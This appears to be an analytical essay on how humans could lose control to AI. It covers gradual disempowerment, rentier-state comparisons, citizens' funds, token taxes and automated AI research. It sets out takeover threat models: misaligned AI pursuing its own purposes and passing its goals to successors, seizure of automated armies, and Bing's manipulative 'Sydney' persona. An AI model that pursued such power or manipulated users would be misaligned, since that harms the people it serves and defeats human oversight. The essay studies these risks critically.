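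People would start this process by choosing AI because they like it. An AI can be patient with everyone at once, and more patient than most people's friends. It could become the colleague, tutor or therapist they confide in, and also pick and summarise their news. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, but so many users were intensely attached to GPT-4o that the company couldn't ignore the outcry. Duvenaud accepts that these users got what they wanted. He is interested in the fact that people campaigned to spend resources on keeping a particular AI running, and that this AI wasn't especially persuasive.

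The same episode fits an argument that Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, made in 2023: AI systems that win attention, money or computing power will be copied more, and those that don't will disappear. Hendrycks expects this selection to favour selfish systems, as it generally does in nature, and thinks it could end in human extinction. For now, people do most of the selecting, so an AI survives mainly by pleasing them. The danger grows if other AI systems start doing the selecting.

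In one odd case, an idea has already passed through both people and machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody and manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. The episode did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies can take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

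Culture is the least developed part of the argument, as Duvenaud more or less admits. Because culture shapes what people want, it is hard to say when it has stopped serving them. Kulveit and colleagues offer a useful comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture could likewise produce more than ever while having less effect on where society goes.

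### Soldiers, police and officials

A government can only do what its staff are willing to do. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats the public badly enough risks losing the loyalty of the police, who are members of that public. Duvenaud notes that if a stranger went on the radio today and announced he was president, people could phone soldiers they knew to find out whether it was true. With an automated army, the real ruler might be whoever had the administrator's password, and outsiders would have no soldiers to call to find out who that was.

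AI would also make protest easier to prevent. In 2022, Canadian truck drivers blocked the centre of Ottawa for weeks over a vaccine rule. Duvenaud expects that people in the future won't have big trucks or any other means of disruption that a government couldn't easily take away. Drago and Laine are less certain how AI would affect coups, since automation lets fewer people control an army but also lets its owners write permissions into code. For example, a law requiring several people to approve each order could be enforced more strictly on machines than it ever has been on soldiers.

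Ministries have ordinary reasons to use AI. It can work all night, applies rules consistently, and doesn't take bribes or form its own faction. Politicians already rely on advisers, and AI advice may make them better at their jobs. But if AI drafts the laws, explains them to ministers and carries them out, citizens may need an AI even to find out what rule they have broken. Elections could continue even though elected politicians decided very little.

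### How good a guide are oil states?

Governments also depend on their citizens for taxes, but some live mainly on income from a source like oil instead. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and their governments gain little by educating a workforce. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the idea that AI revenue would have the same effect everywhere. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% from corporate taxes in 2022.

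The intelligence curse also differs from gradual disempowerment in who loses. Drago and Laine expect a small group of people to keep running the most powerful states and companies, at least for a while, and the other 99% to lose their bargaining power. That would not be a takeover by AI systems, though it could well turn into one later.

Oil states have a more mixed record than the word "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, just over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor. *Position*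 (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is very hard to reconcile with those figures.

Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker. The country has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But most of those minerals are still in the ground, so they bring in no money. In the passage Drago and Laine quote, the World Bank blames war, instability and authoritarian rule.

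Oil money makes neglect possible, but whether it happens depends on other factors. Norway avoided it because it already had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. In Oman, according to Eibl and Hertog, the rulers spent generously because they feared a revolt.

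AI would probably close off Oman's route, because a ruler with automated police has less to fear. Norway's route would stay open, and several of the countries that lead in AI are established democracies, so they start in a better position than most oil producers did. AI also looks worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries.

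The comparison with oil also fails on how a government gets the money. An oil field can't move, but a government that wants to live off AI has to tax companies that can move their profits, and most countries have no leading AI company. Bastani and colleagues show that a shift from wages to profits could strain European budgets, because governments there tax wages more heavily. If the rates were, for example, 40% and 25%, the treasury would lose €15 for every €100 that moved from wages to profits. In their main scenario the economy grows by 12%, but if public services keep up with demand, budget deficits rise by nearly 1% of the economy. If foreigners supply all the extra capital, the budget worsens even when governments don't expand services at all.

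A government in that position would value workers more as taxpayers, at least for a time, so it would have a strong reason to protect their jobs. It might also save money by letting hospitals and schools get worse. A few countries with very profitable AI companies could come to resemble oil states, while in many others citizens would earn less and there would be no windfall to make up for it.

### Giving everyone an income

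Kulveit and colleagues think that when a well-functioning state tries to fix a failing economy, it can move the problem somewhere else. Their example is redistribution. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and pays $15,000 of it in tax. She then loses her job to AI. The government taxes AI companies and pays her $40,000 a year, so she is $5,000 better off.

Her position as a citizen has changed much more than her income. Before, the treasury would have lost money if she had emigrated or gone on strike, but now it would save $40,000 if she left. She depends on the government for everything she lives on and has nothing to withhold in return. The AI companies are now the taxpayers that ministers can't risk upsetting. When these companies ask for lighter regulation, or for permission to automate the police, they can point to the revenue the state would lose without them, as she once could.

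Duvenaud also expects politics to become nastier. When people earn their own living, one person's success seldom makes others worse off. If everyone lives on shares of a fixed public budget, each group gains by persuading the government that it deserves more than the others, and people without jobs have plenty of time to do it. He thinks governments would find this unbearable and restrict protest. His interviewer wasn't sure, because it seemed odd to him that people would lose their power by becoming such effective activists, and he doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force governments to restrict protest.

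Retired people are a partial counterexample, because politicians court them even though in many rich countries they live largely on public payments and pay comparatively little tax. But they vote in large numbers, and they live among workers who expect to retire one day. If the whole population depended on public payments, people would still have votes, but there would be no such workers among them.

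Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content by regulating it, but would then have more control over what they read about the government. It could let voters decide more issues directly, but whoever shaped their opinions would then have more power. Money, law and opinion can each be used for or against people's interests. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence governments and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues see nothing in the connections between these systems that favors good influence over bad.

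Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, had already argued that AI could cause a catastrophe through an accumulation of smaller harms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario as one in which harms such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights weaken society until some event sets off a collapse. That collapse would happen at a identifiable time. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require a collapse, because the systems may keep working well but stop serving people.

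### From a smaller share to too little to live on

Duvenaud thinks relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less influence, could last a long time. Nearly everything would get cheaper, and people would enjoy luxury apartments while a machine economy grew around them. Nobody would have much reason to marginalize them further.

This changes when the growing economy runs short of something that people also need, such as land or energy. Imagine that households live on public payments and spend a tenth of this income on energy. The payments rise by 10% a year, while the price of energy doubles every two years as automated companies bid for it. After five years, the households' income has risen by 61%, but the same amount of energy costs 35% of it. After a little over nine years, that energy costs all of their income.

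Even a small share of national output would protect people from this if the share stayed fixed and energy prices rose no faster than output, but a share that kept shrinking while prices rose with the whole economy would not. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment therefore also depends on politics. By the time energy became scarce, people would need enough influence to increase the payments they receive or to reserve some land and energy for themselves, and in this account they would already have lost most of that influence.

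Taking the last of people's land might not look like an attack. Duvenaud points out that some people already defend property taxes because they push older owners out of houses that are too big for them. A later government might make the same argument about a family whose acre of land gets enough sunlight to run millions of digital minds. Kulveit and colleagues mention other possibilities. Companies might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use, and a state might come to treat human involvement as a security risk and remove it.

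The interviewer objected that Earth is tiny compared with the rest of the solar system, so machines could leave people a generous reserve while giving up almost nothing. Duvenaud replied that somebody would have to promise this on everyone's behalf and be able to keep the promise. A city with one government can protect the forest next to it, but if the city grows one house at a time, some neighbour will always want a bit more of the forest. He concludes that good outcomes probably need strong global coordination, which he also finds frightening. People would have to arrange it while they still have influence.

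### How fast this could happen

*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't say how long any of this would take. Kulveit and colleagues quote other people's dates, including Critch's, without adopting them. By "gradual" they mean that people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated revolt. They also note that societies have changed radically within a few years when governments seized property or revoked rights. Their argument allows for a takeover five or fifty years after human-level AI.

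Competition probably has the most effect on how quickly institutions stop needing people. The first firms and politicians to rely on AI succeed, and their rivals copy them. A summary by 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical board that later tries to overrule its AI, and the company's share price collapses because the AI's plan really was better. Primary schools and parish councils face less competitive pressure than exporters and armies, so people would lose influence over some institutions faster than others.

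How quickly organisations replace their people also matters. If neither hires anyone, a company that loses 15% of its staff each year will be half its size in just over four years, and a ministry that loses 5% a year will take more than thirteen. Layoffs would speed this up. Laws and loyalties may take longer to change. South Korea and Taiwan took two generations to get from mass schooling to free elections. A constitution can fail in a week, but it can also outlast the conditions that produced it.

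People might also fight back. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe only feedback that makes things worse, and that the societies they describe move towards disaster with hardly any opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who propose ways to resist and explain why competition would undermine those efforts. But he is right that strikes, bans and new political movements barely affect the outcome in their account. Serious resistance could delay disempowerment for decades or reverse it. It could also provoke a crisis in which somebody uses an automated army.

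Duvenaud thinks people's position will most likely weaken slowly until AI runs much of the military and people have little connection to the state, and that a coup or some other quick seizure of power will follow. Most of the takeover interval would then pass in the slow phase, which would last until somebody saw a chance to seize power and took it.

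## Whether obedient AI, ownership and voting would keep people in charge

If AI systems do what their users ask, whoever seizes power at the end of the slow phase will be a person. Tom Davidson builds on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025). He thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding the power. He can imagine everyone losing control despite aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

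Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit, commenting under Davidson's essay, uses it to describe AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks people could lose control even with AI like this. He would agree with Davidson if the word meant AI that carries out what humanity would want on full reflection. The weaker meaning is a better test, because defining aligned AI as AI that secures a good future would assume the answer.

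### Honest advisers

Suppose the American president, the Chinese leader and the heads of the main AI companies all have truthful advisers far more intelligent than they are. Davidson expects the advisers to warn these leaders if they are about to lose control, and he expects the leaders to listen because they have so much to lose. Only a few dozen people would have to agree on a response. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish a partner who broke a promise. They would also have years to act, with better AI to help them than anyone has today.

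Cooperation is easier when two sides deal with each other repeatedly, but only while each can punish the other. In an invented example, two governments each gain 3 points a year if both keep humans in command of their armies, and 1 point a year if neither does. A government that breaks the agreement gains 5 points in the first year and 1 point a year after that, because the other retaliates. If each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, keeping the agreement is worth 30 points in total and breaking it is worth 14. But if the first government to break it gets a lead that the other can never close, it gains 5 points every year, and breaking the agreement is worth 50.

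Davidson, arguing against himself, adds that the governments might be unable to check on each other. To be sure that another country's AI would honour a deal, a country would need its own AI to inspect the other AI's training data and code. The other country would refuse, for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on what it learned. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out in the comments that the two sides also have to divide the gains from cooperating, with no obviously correct way to do it. Some leaders might knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI have everything afterwards.

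Kulveit objects instead that the adviser may not work for the person it advises. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (February 2025), he argues that the most intelligent AI will probably come from a powerful company or government, rather than being a faithful personal representative that someone runs in a garage. By then, weaker AI will already have changed what those institutions reward. If an American government AI serves the state in general, he suggests, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country is on its way to a dictatorship, which many officials and citizens would resist.

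Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. One answer is that a well-designed government wouldn't let any single official change them, because that official could then use the AI to rule alone. Changing the goals might take a law, a court's approval and the consent of several agencies, each of which consults the same AI. That would be slow but possible, since Congress already changes the goals of agencies whose work few of its members understand.

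People might also be unable to get honest advice. Davidson imagines companies that stop offering truthful AI on topics where its answers make the companies look bad, while customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political party. He found this story more convincing than he expected, but still not very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other topics. Employees of AI companies would also want the truth, and could use honest models internally even if their companies sold flattering ones. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests a less deliberate failure, in which a society that already reasons poorly can't recognise the problem or organise a response.

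Good advice from AI would most help people who already have power. It is hard to see how a small, well-informed group with obedient AI could lose everything by accident, so for them the objection nearly defeats the claim. An unemployed accountant with an equally honest adviser would learn that she was losing influence, but she would still need some way to stop it. For most people, advice probably delays the loss of control by helping them use their votes and property well while these still count.

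Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI needn't be a loss. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, and a person whose AI manages her affairs better than she could may have more control over her life. This is right as long as she can dismiss the AI and somebody will enforce the dismissal.

### What happened to the landowners

In the objection from ownership, Davidson argues that if AI earns no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest the money for them, as fund managers do now. Even if AI did earn wages, companies could keep making copies until the wage only just covered the cost of running one, leaving AI nothing to save. If wages stayed higher than that, governments could tax away more than half.

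AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a historical counterexample in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025). Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital in nearly every society and controlled its politics. Industry needed enormous investment in factories, canals and railways, so the aristocrats seemed ideally placed to own the new economy. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

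Millidge thinks this happened partly because capital changed. A landlord knew what a field would yield but not what a cotton mill would earn, so he couldn't charge a mill owner everything the site was worth. The mill owner kept the difference and built another mill. Spreading money across the whole economy wouldn't have solved the problem, because most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily buy into. Even shareholders who pick the right company usually know much less about it than its managers.

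Small losses of this kind add up. With one round of growth a year, if the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1% each round, it takes 69 years to halve. If it shrinks by 50% each round, they own less than 1% of the economy after seven years. Millidge thinks incumbents today capture less than half of new value.

English landowners, however, kept their land. Guy Shrubsole's 2019 analysis, cited in La Vie des idées' *The Oligarchs Charter*, found that less than 1% of the population still owned over half of England. Corporations, oligarchs and bankers owned about as much of England as the aristocracy and gentry did. Several readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of the nobility are still rich, though others replied that most noble families no longer are and that the French royal family did much worse. The English case fits relative disempowerment rather well, because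 the owners kept their property and lived comfortably, but land came to matter less and other people made the important decisions.

Duvenaud made a similar comparison when he talked to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, saying that kings once owned everything and held absolute power but ended up as figureheads. A commenter under Davidson's essay answered that this decline was hardly gentle. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up their powers politely because they had seen what happened to kings who didn't. On this reading, the monarchy's history is a better precedent for a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in the rest.

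A larger problem for Millidge's argument is that the industrialists who displaced the landlords were working for themselves. One reader pointed out that a duke who owned 5% of the country's capital would have kept his 5% if 5% of its industrialists and workers had also been devoted to making him richer. Obedient AI would work for its owners in the same way. Millidge's argument applies to independent AI agents that can build up their own wealth, and he recommends preventing populations of such agents from emerging.

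If AI stays obedient, the aristocracy's decline shows that some human owners could quickly lose out to others, but not that AI would come to own the economy. According to a comment on Davidson's essay, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2025, however good the advice they received. The same rules would keep out most AI systems. These rules favour people with access to the best investments, which concentrates wealth further.

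### A fund that owns half the economy

Ownership by everyone might not solve this. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, AI and robots do all the work, and all the AI systems are obedient. The country's companies make $10 trillion a year in profit, and a public fund owns half the shares in each of them. The fund pays out its $5 trillion equally, so every citizen gets $50,000 a year.

The companies' managers could shrink the fund's share of the economy by starting every new project in a new company in which the fund owned nothing. If all growth happened in these companies while the economy doubled three times, the fund's share of profits would fall from 50% to 6.25%. Each citizen would still get $50,000, so few people might notice or mind. Parliament could give the fund half of every new company when it was founded, and obedient AI auditors would be good at catching evasion. But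 managers could then lobby against the law or found the companies abroad.

With half the shares, the fund would also be in a weak position in a vote. It could block a board of directors it disliked but couldn't appoint one by itself. If it lost even one share, the other owners could outvote it by acting together.

A government could take the payments too. For example, parliament might let ministers appoint the fund's trustees during an emergency. The trustees divert a tenth of the money to defence. A year later, ministers stop paying people convicted of rioting, then people who organise illegal protests. Finally, they replace the payment with an allowance they set each year. Citizens would still legally own the fund. In his comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, which descends from bodies that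 have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in the charges and could spend the money, but the monarch now has almost no say in either.

Voters and judges could object at each of these steps, but someone would have to carry out the judges' orders. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that property rights rest on the legal system's commitment to punish criminals, even when punishment costs more than the crime did. If there were no clerks or police left who might refuse a minister's orders, the fund's safety would depend on whether the machines obeyed the court or the minister when the two disagreed.

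Ngo adds that economists usually ask what is rational at the margin, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. If a tyrant occasionally executes people who seem disloyal, the rest may start denouncing one another to prove their loyalty. The government in the example would lose almost nothing by cutting off a few hundred protest organisers, but doing so could keep millions of people at home. Unlike workers who lose their savings, citizens of this country would have no wages to live on.

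Private owners would be in a similar position. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) draws on Jeffrey Winters's argument that liberal democracies are oligarchies whose richest members leave the protection of their property to an impersonal state. A billionaire who relied on police robots to guard a data centre would depend on whoever commanded them, as the fund would. But a few billionaires could more easily agree to buy their own robots.

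Davidson proposes a version that relies less on annual political decisions. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, make them invest it, and let them spend only the returns. A government that wanted the money back would have to take it from millions of separate accounts, which would be harder to disguise than a change of trustees. But these owners would have less power than ordinary investors. Claassen argues that property gives its owner political power only if the owner can decide how to invest it. Someone who only receives payments can't, for example, threaten to move a factory.

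The strongest protection would be to divide command over the machines. For example, the police systems could refuse any order to change the fund unless parliament, a court and the fund's elected trustees had all approved it. Engineers from several institutions could check that nobody had altered this rule. People would have to build this in before a minister had automated police to use against them. If the arrangement lasted, it would refute the claim that obedient AI leaves people without influence. A fund without this protection might only delay people's loss of control, giving them a good income until somebody powerful wanted the money.

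### Laws passed in time

People could get such protections by voting for them while governments still need their work and taxes. Kulveit objects in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that this kind of answer shifts the problem from one part of society to another. When he says people will lose economic power, others reply that the state will redistribute income. When he says the state will need people less, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. When he says AI will reshape culture, they suggest an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable, but all these protections weaken for the same reason, and each failure puts more strain on the rest.

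Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing people. The chance that all three fail is less than 1% if the failures are independent, but 20% if one cause brings them all down together. Kulveit doesn't show that the true chance is near the higher figure. Davidson reasonably asks why three systems that influence one another and mostly serve people now wouldn't keep one another serving people. The answer may depend on whether people change the laws before or after they lose their wages.

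People's votes would also be worth less if AI shaped their opinions. Davidson thinks people with money will decide which culture succeeds, because they will be paying for it. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want to pay for, and that writers with almost no money already influence some very rich readers. Another commenter suggests that even if groups that favour people paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that might be enough to make their content about as engaging as the rest, and readers might prefer it.

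The token tax is one law that governments could pass early. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Each country would tax the AI used there, so a country with no AI companies would still get revenue.

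AI companies could misreport how many tokens they used, so Irwin, Wu and Barez want the cloud companies that run the models to check. They would first try to verify the count without looking inside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself. Rates would vary by type of model, partly because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

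The three argue that governments should pass robot taxes such as this one before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. They limit the proposal to a period when wages are a much smaller share of income but people are still the main consumers. They would also exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment. If people's purchases, all of them AI services, fell from 70% of output to 14%, as in the earlier example of an economy that outgrows its consumers, a 10% tax would bring in 1.4% of output instead of 7%. Taxing sales between businesses as well would raise more but discourage investment.

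A token tax would therefore help most while people still had considerable influence. It could pay for schools, pensions or a citizens' fund, but it wouldn't give the government a new reason to need its citizens, apart from their spending on AI. By itself, the tax would prolong the period in which people had influence. Voting could do more if people used it early to pass a law on who commands automated police and armies, because that law could protect later laws.

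### Rule by a few people

Even if all these protections failed most people, some people would still be giving AI its orders. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies could lose power to AI that obeyed them. He suggests that, at worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then come out and control whatever those systems had won. He accepts that everyone else could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it.

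Kulveit doubts that people at the top have as much control as this assumes. The head of a large company or state often serves the organisation more than it serves them, and a chief executive who puts safety before profit may soon lose the job. Institutions would favour AI that protected their interests, even against their own leaders. But the board that dismisses a chief executive is also made up of people, and it answers to shareholders. Humans would lose control altogether only if every one of these people became powerless or stopped objecting.

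People might stop objecting to AI gaining power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that people will voluntarily give AI more and more power, even if it is aligned with its users and developers. One reader of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* welcomed the idea. He compared humans to aristocrats who became industrialists and came to value other people's freedom above their own class's dominance, and thought people might likewise come to see advanced AI systems as persons who deserve a share of the future. An obedient AI would also carry out its owner's order to take over, without needing anyone else's consent.

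Davidson's most developed story of this kind has about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People come to accept AI pursuing its own preferences some of the time. Those who disagree use less AI and found fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that keeps over 99% of what it produces for its own purposes. No AI in this story seeks power, but these systems are not obedient. It is a good account of how mild misalignment could become serious, and it supports Davidson's view that disempowering everyone usually requires some misalignment.

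The oligarchy objection therefore succeeds against the strongest form of the claim. If AI stays obedient and people lose their economic value, the most likely result is that a small group rules everyone else, which isn't an AI takeover. The great majority would still be disempowered, and the mistakes or choices of fewer people could turn human rule into AI rule. Handing an army over to AI would require persuading millions of voters in a democracy, but perhaps only a few dozen people in an oligarchy.

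## What could bring a takeover before AI runs the economy

A few dozen people also decide how the leading AI companies use their newest models, and they can set those models to work on AI research months before anyone outside the companies uses them. If the research then speeds up enough, people could lose control while most firms, hospitals and armies still run much as they do now. The takeover would come soon after AI reaches human level.

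### Research without researchers

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would be able to design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen through software alone. AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and find better training methods, better data and more efficient code. The next systems are more capable or cheaper to run, so the same chips can support more and better research, which leads to further improvements sooner. A company can start using a better model almost at once, without first building power stations or robots.

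That research staff could be far larger than those of today's leading AI companies, which employ thousands of people. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

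Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated in 2025 what such a staff would achieve. His median estimate was that a company's algorithms would become 100,000 to a million times as efficient in the first year after full automation. He defines full automation as the point at which the company could remove all but five or ten of its human researchers and slow down by less than 5%. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. At threefold a year, a millionfold gain would take twelve to thirteen years, and at tenfold it would take six.

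Greenblatt starts with about 15,000 copies of an AI, each working sixty times as fast as a person, in a company whose human staff are equivalent to about 600 top researchers. The copies give the company 25 times as many researchers, but he counts this as roughly a sixfold gain because adding people to a project brings diminishing returns. Multiplying by the sixtyfold speed gives about 350 times as much research labour. He then assumes that labour and computing power contribute equally to progress, so research would speed up by the square root of 350, or about 19 times, which is close to his median guess of 15.

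Each of these numbers is a guess. If labour had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the same staff would speed up research only about fourfold. Greenblatt's own range is wide, with a 25% chance of less than 2.5 orders of magnitude (about two years of ordinary progress) and a 25% chance of more than 12.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt describes what a millionfold gain in effective compute might produce. A company would go from having the equivalent of a million excellent researchers to having four billion workers, each well beyond the best human in most fields. He thinks they would have about an even chance of changing technology within a year as much as molecular nanotechnology would, and that people probably couldn't control them with anything like current methods. He calls all this speculative, but it shows why such an AI workforce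 wouldn't need firms or ministries to adopt it before it could take over. If it were misaligned, it could pass its goals on to its successors and develop technology that people had no defence against.

### Seventeen months or five years

Full automation could make research much faster without starting an explosion, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues use a number, *r*, to measure the returns to research effort. Roughly, each doubling of research effort eventually doubles software quality *r* times. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality then comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

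They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At the average of these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

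The same formula fits infinitely many further doublings into the following two months. That is impossible, so the model must break down at some point, and nobody knows how soon. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, where each doubling takes longer than the last. If each took 10% longer than the one before, nine doublings would take about five years.

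### Waiting for chips

AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the sceptic's argument. AI research depends on experiments, so once a company is using its chips as well as it can, additional researchers would only wait for the same chips. And since ideas get harder to find, each new one would need more experiments than the last.

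Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. They got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour and computing power are good substitutes. The second assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and it finds that labour and computing power are closer to complements, so extra labour helps little without more computing power.

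So a great deal depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at a large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when a developer uses a lot of computing power. Someone who tested it only on small models might have rejected it. This also suggests that past software progress depended partly on growing supplies of chips, in which case *r* would be lower in a laboratory whose supply had stopped growing.

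Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many researchers there are. The largest training runs can last three months or more. With only four runs a year, each new model would have to be about 32 times as efficient as the last to achieve Greenblatt's millionfold gain. He expects companies to shorten their runs, partly by training smaller models. They could also keep improving one model without retraining it from scratch, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also raises the possibility that self-improvement stalls because developers can't expand their testing fast enough while keeping it reliable.

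These are good reasons to doubt a millionfold gain in a year, but weaker reasons to expect AI to spread through the economy first. Even a fourfold speed-up would fit four years of AI progress into one, while hospitals, courts and factories would keep changing at about their usual pace. Christiano's picture of gradual self-improvement allows for a speed-up of that size.

### Good at research and little else

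AI might become excellent at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. AI can practise making a program faster because a computer can time the result, but it has no comparable way to find out within minutes whether a diplomatic strategy was wise.

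AI's uneven skill could also stall AI research. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls from $100 million to just over $50 million, then stops falling. An outsider who saw only the first few months might mistake the drop for the start of an intelligence explosion.

For the slow side, this is probably a better answer than the shortage of chips, because taking over a world full of people seems to require more than skill at optimising code. But progress might not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI pursuing better benchmark scores could discover, say, a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use. It could then pick up other skills quickly. Even an AI that excelled only at software might be dangerous, because power grids, banks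 and armies all depend on software.

### Claude's share of the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. The share was under 1% in February, though Chan and colleagues date the 1% to March. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is far from independent, but an error large enough to hide the trend seems unlikely.

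How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work is left for people. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, projects would take 74% as long, so research would go about 35% faster. At 90%, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the gain would come from automating the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest.

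Other evidence points to rapid improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems could reproduce about 20% of results in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This result matters more than another gain in coding because sceptics often expect AI to take longest to match humans at judgements such as what to try next.

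Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback loop was already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and roughly estimated that each additional point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so this works out to about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, Claude would have had to make staff about nine times as productive.

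Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and Redwood Research also doubts it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood still expects faster researchers to speed up AI progress more than Anthropic expects. It guesses that the speed of AI progress would double if research labour became about five times as fast. Anthropic thinks a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it has seen.

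The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but it was getting stronger. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%.

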